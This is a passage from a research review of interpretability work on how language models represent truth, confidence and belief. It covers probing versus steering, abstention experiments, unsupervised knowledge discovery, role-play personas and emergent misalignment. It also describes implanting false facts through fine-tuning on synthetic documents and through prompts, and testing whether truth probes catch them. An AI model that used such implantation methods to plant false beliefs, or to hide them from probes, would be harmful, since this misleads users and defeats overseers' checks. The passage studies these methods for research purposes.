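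Probing worked best when $\lambda$ was close to $\tau$, the average variance per coordinate, while steering worked best when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times $\tau$. The table gives the AUROC of the best probe, and the steering effect at $\lambda=\tau$ as a share of the effect of steering with the difference in means. In the last column, the texts used for probing and steering had the same format.

| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Steering at $\lambda=\tau$ | Same, with matched texts |
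|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma-3-12B | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.981 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.966 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-3-12B | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The best directions for the two tasks differed in every row, under both conditions. The value for Gemma is 1.30 because matching the texts cut the effect of the difference in means to a third. Even in that case, the directions that steered most strongly were closer to the difference in means than the best probes were. In a separate sweep over ten layers per model, directions nearer the difference in means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

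The probe directions at $\lambda=\tau$ had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the shape of each steering curve well by assuming that only the part of a push along the difference in means matters. This resembles the example in which later layers use only the first coordinate. It may also explain why Marks and Tegmark often changed more verdicts with the difference in means than with logistic regression. A weak response to steering along a probe's weights is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the signal.

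In Gemma, an extreme case, the difference in means for truthfulness separated true answers from false ones poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.596. Yet steering along it raised the true answer's log-likelihood by 0.56 relative to the best false answer, which multiplies their probability ratio by about 1.75. Most of that vector is variation that neither identifies true answers nor affects the output, but the rest still shifts the model toward true answers.

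Llama's layer 28, near the top of the network, is close to the opposite case, with a truth signal that is readable but hardly used. The best probe there reached 0.937, but pushing along the difference in means changed the log-likelihood margin by only 0.011, compared with 0.333 at layer 14. The allowed side effect was larger at layer 28, so a smaller push cannot explain the drop. Sentiment steering still worked well at that layer, though perhaps by directly raising the scores of words such as "good". By layer 28, the model has probably finished most of the processing in which truth could influence its choice of answer.

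Probes also usually transferred between models better than the difference in means did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text and used them to transfer directions from one model to another. Probes kept 81 to 91% of their advantage over guessing, while the difference in means kept 44 to 93% of its steering effect. Probes kept more in 11 of 12 comparisons, but some of their loss is hard to see when AUROCs are close to the maximum of 1. On a scale without a maximum, probes kept more in 9 of 12. The directions for reading a concept seem to correspond more closely across models than the directions for changing it, although imperfect maps may account for some of the difference.

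### Does confidence control abstention?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether models use their output uncertainty more directly than a probe can. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, first gave models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, and recorded the probability of the chosen answer, adjusted for calibration. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. Because they measured confidence before offering this option, the measurement could not simply reflect a decision to abstain.

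OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the others was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its earlier confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o abstained half the time at 77% confidence. That threshold is uncertain, because the coefficients they give for confidence alone imply

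$$\frac{2.746}{4.871}\approx56\% .$$

In another phase, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. The threshold and the model's earlier confidence had similar effects on abstention. The model was much more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, even though it had been told to answer in such cases. The confidence models stated in words also predicted abstention independently, although it was worse at identifying correct answers.

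These results about confidence are correlational, so the researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly when it could abstain. The gap between the probability of its best answer and the probability of abstaining was large for half of these questions and small for the other half. The researchers used the difference between the two halves' mean activations as the confidence direction. The table shows the effect of steering on 500 other questions, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

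| Steering | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% |
| None | 28.2% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% |

The pushes were at most 6% as long as the residual stream vector. Opposite pushes of equal length had opposite effects, which general disruption would be unlikely to produce. The direction clearly affects abstention, but perhaps not through confidence. The researchers selected the questions partly by the probability of abstaining, which averaged 0.27 in one half and 0.12 in the other. So the direction probably contains a component for choosing the fifth option, just as Brzezinka's familiarity direction may contain one for refusal.

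A mediation analysis attributes 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence. The researchers define that shift as the change in

$$\max(p_1,p_2,p_3,p_4)-p_5 ,$$

where $p_5$ is the probability of abstaining. But Gemma always chose the most likely option, so it abstained exactly when this quantity was negative. A shift in it would therefore accompany any change in the abstention rate, even if the direction only promoted the fifth option and had nothing to do with confidence.

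A direction from the first phase, when the model could not yet abstain, would avoid this problem. The researchers took theirs from the second phase because they wanted the representation the model uses while deciding. The experiments make it likely that models use some form of confidence when they abstain, but the steering result is weaker evidence of this than the swing of nearly 60 points suggests.

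### Choosing an intervention

Steering with a long vector can change behaviour by moving activations to values they never reach in ordinary use. The later layers' response may then be weak evidence of how the model normally works. This objection applies most to the familiarity features in Gemma 2, because Ferrando and colleagues steered with such long vectors.

Comparing a push with the length of the whole vector can be misleading. Suppose the vector has a length of 100, but its projection onto a truth direction is only +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A push of 6% of the vector's length is then three times the distance between the two groups, and moves a false statement from −1 to 5. The distance between the group averages is a better scale, and Marks and Tegmark used it to set the size of their pushes. It also helps to size the pushes so that every direction disrupts neutral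 text equally, as Sadeghi and Becker did, but they point out that this doesn't guarantee equal disruption on the task.

Removing an SAE feature has the advantage of setting it to a value it often has, since most features are inactive on most inputs. Projecting out a dense direction also sets its coordinate to zero, but that may be far from any normal value if the coordinate's average isn't close to zero. Removing several SAE features at once can still create an unusual combination. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model always answered "True" or "False" and that removing the shared features took away only 5.7% of the activation's length on average. These checks rule out a collapse of the output but would not detect a disturbance that only made "False" more likely.

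The difference in means is a better first test of whether a model uses a signal than SAE features are. It includes whatever separates the group averages, even if the SAE's dictionary has no feature for it. It also steered truthfulness more strongly than the best probe in most of Sadeghi and Becker's comparisons. They did not test SAE features, so the reason to prefer it over those features is that a dictionary can miss part of the signal. For the same reason, the inert incorrectness features in Llama and Gemma do not show that the models do not use an error signal. That signal may lie in other features or outside the SAE's reconstruction.

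SAE features are more useful once a dense direction has been shown to have an effect, because they let researchers inspect the direction's parts and remove them separately. In Gemma-2-9B, removing 16 features, chosen by taking their activations into account, flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole truth direction. Removing style features and content features separately could also help show whether style or content explains the effect of steering with the correctness direction in Qwen2-7B.

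## Beliefs given to a model by a role, a prompt or training

The strongest test of a belief reading uses cases where the model's belief differs from the truth, because the two coincide on facts the model knows. Researchers can create many such cases by giving a model a role, asserting something false in its prompt or training it on false documents. They then need evidence, independent of the reading they are testing, that the model has adopted the belief.

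### Looking for knowledge without labels

A probe trained on truth labels learns what people consider true, which is a drawback if the model disagrees. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. They answered each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and subtracted the average activation of all "Yes" versions and of all "No" versions, so that the two words themselves no longer separated the pairs. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) then trains a probe $p$ to minimise

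$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2 ,$$

where $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the two versions. The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 cost 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25.

A simpler variant applies PCA to the differences between the two versions and classifies each question by the sign of the top component. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that this variant works about 97 to 98% as well as CCS, so the consistency requirement seems to add little. Both methods still need a few labels to decide which side means "true".

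Farquhar and colleagues proved that properties other than knowledge can also satisfy the consistency requirement. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe with $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$ has zero loss, because the two values add up to one and the smaller is always zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent it, so they also ran experiments.

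In the first, the researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, film reviews, each followed by a sentence calling the review positive or negative. The unlabelled methods classified the reviews well. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and many of the 50 CCS probes instead separated the texts by the added word, some of the probes with 100% accuracy.

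It is odd at first that the word survives the subtraction, since both versions of a text end in the same one. A simple model shows how it can. Let $\ell$ be +1 if the sentence says "positive" and −1 if it says "negative". Let $s$ be the review's real sentiment and $w$ the added word, also coded as ±1. Suppose the activation is

$$x=\ell a+wb+\ell s\,t+\ell w\,c .$$

The difference between the two versions is $2a+2s\,t+2w\,c$. The word's own vector $b$ cancels, and subtracting the averages removes $a$. This leaves $t$, which marks whether the sentence is right about the review, and $c$, which marks a combination of the sentence and the added word. If $t$ and $c$ are at right angles, and the words are added at random to equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the top component is whichever of the two is longer. On this account, Chinchilla represented a meaningless combination more strongly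 than correctness. But when the task was to choose the topic of a text, the correct choice remained the top component and the added word came second.

As a more realistic distraction, Farquhar and colleagues inserted a character's opinion, choosing at random between "Alice thinks it is positive" and "Alice thinks it is negative". The methods that use no labels then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned T5 model, this happened only when the prompt repeated her view several times. The researchers acknowledge that the probes might only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurs twice.

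A third experiment avoided such verbal cues. The prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it did not include her answer for the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answer for texts about companies while staying accurate on other topics. PCA mostly predicted the correct topic. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, so a researcher without labels could not have known which probes to trust.

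Logistic regression with labels did well throughout, though the paper reports its accuracy on the same data it was trained on. It reads the same kind of dense activations as the other methods, so their failures come from the lack of labels and not from the dense basis. But labels for truth help only when the goal is to find truth. Burns had argued that few features in a model behave like truth, so researchers could list the candidates and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues reply that representing the beliefs of many groups and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and that each of these sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own. Removing one distracting feature is not enough either, since the next most salient feature may not be knowledge, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out.

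### True given the preceding text

A prompt can also change where a statement falls along a truth direction found with labels. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) places supporting or contradicting premises before a claim. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in the northern winter support the answer "December" and contradict "June".

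The table shows the average probability of truth that a difference-in-means probe assigned to an answer in Llama-2-7B. The researchers trained the probe without premises.

| Text before the answer | Premises support it | Premises contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| No premises | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Premises called correct | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Premises called incorrect | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The 0.49 is an average over both right and wrong answers. The probe's output depended heavily on whether the prompt called the premises correct. The premises are school-level science that the model may well know, and if it relied on its own judgement, what the prompt said about them should make no difference. In a comparison of OLMo models, instruction tuning strengthened this dependence on the prompt in the later layers.

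Irrelevant text also shifted the probability. Random characters in place of the premises shifted it 68% as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises shifted it 79% as much. These scores ignore the direction of the shift, so noise counts as much as a systematic error. Training the probe on examples with premises lowered the scores to 51% and 61%.

Schouten and colleagues also pushed the premises' activations towards "false" in Llama-2-13B. The probability of the answers those premises supported fell by at most about ten percentage points. The model seems to use a premise's position on the truth direction when it evaluates a later claim, which is some evidence for the use condition. But one can reason from an assumption without believing it, and a signal for "true given this text" would produce the same result.

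Context can change the truth direction itself, as well as a statement's position along it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares truth directions with and without added context and finds that they are at right angles in early layers and closer together in the middle ones. Relevant context usually changes them more than random context does. A method for reading a model's beliefs while it plays a role will therefore probably need recalibrating for each prompt format.

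### Playing Darwin

A model playing Charles Darwin will assert that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked whether its activations then represent the claim as true. They used ten historical figures and five generic characters from past eras. For each, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a difference in activations between them cannot come from whether the statements are actually true.

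Four methods induced the roles in Llama 3.3 70B and, in some cases, Qwen 3 8B. A system prompt described the character's identity, era and manner of speaking. For in-context learning, the prompt contained up to 32 biographical questions and answers that didn't name the person. Fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character. Open character training, the deepest method, trained the model first to prefer responses that fit a written account of the character's worldview, and then on the character's descriptions of itself.

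For comparison, the researchers included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model harmful far more broadly. These models had no historical role, and the researchers tested them on other falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities.

The reading was a logistic probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data. The researchers rescaled its score $s$ as

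$$\frac{s-\bar s_{\text{false}}}{\bar s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{false}}} ,$$

so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones 1. They had trained the probe on plain text but applied it to text in chat format, so they checked that it transferred. On ordinary statements in chat format, its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen. In Llama, it fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. The check shows that the probe still separates facts from falsehoods in a chat, which is necessary for reading a character's beliefs but doesn't show that it reads them.

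The researchers also measured the model's behaviour. They wrote the false claim into the conversation as the model's own and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They used a separate question to test whether the model would reason from the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training | Change in truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
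| Open character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

System prompts and in-context learning also had little effect on the scores. The prompt did establish the role, since the model's answers identified it as the character every time. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes the model's output much more than what it represents as true, and that emergent misalignment changes both.

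The comparison with emergent misalignment is less exact than it looks in the table. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment covers only denials of atrocities and praise for their perpetrators, the two kinds of falsehood whose scores rose most, whereas the behavioural figures cover all thirteen kinds tested. Elsewhere, the paper reports the +0.124 for open character training as a layer 30 result, measured relative to the falsehoods the character would reject. The corresponding result at layer 56, where the transfer check succeeded, is +0.201. The gap between the table's last two rows is therefore uncertain.

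Role-play had a small effect specific to the character. For all 15 characters, under both system prompts and fine-tuning, scores fell less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for falsehoods it would have rejected. The paper gives these gaps as +0.86 for system prompts and +0.93 for fine-tuning, but they seem to be in the probe's original units, since fine-tuning changed the scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05 on the rescaled measure.

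Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. Their results give some reason for concern. The era's false beliefs averaged 0.43 after fine-tuning, up 0.05, so the probe already placed claims such as the one about the aether about 0.38 of the way to true, on average, before the model had any role. Such claims once appeared in textbooks, and a probe sensitive to plausible wording would score them higher than a plain falsehood about a city.

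In reply, the researchers trained another probe to separate the falsehoods a character would believe from those it would reject. Its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. This is weak evidence that the two probes measure different things, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. The truth score also predicted whether the model would defend a claim, which is better evidence. The model defended about 7% of the claims that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. It was also more likely to defend a claim if training had raised that claim's score more, which plausibility alone would not explain.

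### False facts implanted by training

Fine-tuning can implant a particular falsehood instead of a character. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims. The claims included events after the model's training data ended, earlier events, subtle technical errors, and egregious falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated it as fact, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They compared this with the most convincing of 20 system prompts and with a method that edits single facts in the model's weights.

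To test whether the implanted claims took hold, they trained logistic probes at layer 35 on ordinary true and false answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe marked the false claim as true and the real fact it replaced as false. Training on documents achieved this for most claims, but not for the egregious ones. In the successful cases the probe disagrees with the truth labels, as it should if it reads what the model believes.

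The trained models' behaviour supports the same interpretation. They used the false claims in practical tasks and in estimates that depended on the claims only indirectly. They mostly stood by the claims even when told that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles. Egregious claims were brittle, however. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

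The probe also marked most claims given in system prompts as true, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. This probe therefore could not distinguish a claim the model had learned from one it had just read. Its results were false positives if a belief must survive such a challenge, but they correctly identified short-lived beliefs if a belief only has to guide the model's reasoning for the moment.

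The result for prompts appears to conflict with the role-play study, where prompting hardly moved the truth scores, but the two studies used different kinds of prompts. Slocum and colleagues argued for the claim they then tested, while the persona prompts described the speaker and left the model to infer that person's beliefs. The premise experiments suggest that a direct assertion moves a truth reading strongly.

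Training also makes the implanted text more likely, so a probe for likelihood could pass this test too. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried to detect the implanted falsehoods with a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, trained a probe on the real truth labels for all but one of these topics, and tested it on the remaining topic. The probe classified most implanted falsehoods as false, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model represented at least these false claims so much like true ones that the probe could not tell them apart.

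Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combined prompting with training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, a marked field in the prompt stated its false fact. They then put new false facts in that field. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the new fact without attributing it to the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When challenged, the model abandoned the false fact more often than a model trained only on documents about that fact.

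The researchers used a Jacobian lens instead of a truth probe. The lens translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely, and the researchers counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words were much more prominent when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained model, they were about as prominent for false facts as for true ones. The lens requires a list of words rather than labelled statements. However, it was fitted to the original model, so it could miss the signal for falsehood if fine-tuning moved that signal to another direction.

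The lens registered prompted falsehoods as false in the original Qwen model, while Slocum and colleagues' probe registered most of the prompted falsehoods it was tested on as true in Llama. The models and prompts differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but the lens and the probe may not measure the same thing.

### The missing test of sparse features

All these readings are dense, and a brief search found no study that measures SAE features for truth before and after a model takes on a false belief, which limits any comparison of the two methods. The nearest test is in an appendix to *Believe It or Not*, where Slocum and colleagues used an SAE to interpret a difference-in-means version of their stricter probe. They compared the probe's direction with every feature direction in a dictionary and examined the 20 features with the largest dot products, positive or negative.

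Some of these features responded to conspiracy theories or to false geography, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to words that mark something as normal rather than surprising. The synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have detected some implanted claims from the style of their documents. Comparing the dense probe with the dictionary revealed this possible flaw, which the probe's accuracy alone would have hidden. The dot products compare only directions, so they don't show which features are active on the implanted claims.

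*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses SAEs to study which features make up the characters a model plays, but it does not examine the truth of what those characters say. It reports that features of the model's default assistant persona remain active to varying degrees during role-play, while later layers add features specific to the character. This is consistent with a model keeping its own view of the facts while it plays a character such as Darwin, but it is not evidence that the model does so for any particular fact.

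The feature for false geography could be used in a direct test. Researchers could use fine-tuning to implant the claim that Toronto is the capital of Canada, then see whether the feature stops responding to it while still responding to other false claims about capitals. They could also give the original model a role whose character believes the claim, and read both the feature and a dense probe at the same token. The role leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an existing dictionary would still fit. After fine-tuning, they would first have to check that the dictionary still reconstructs the activations well, because a shift in the activations could by itself make the feature stop responding.
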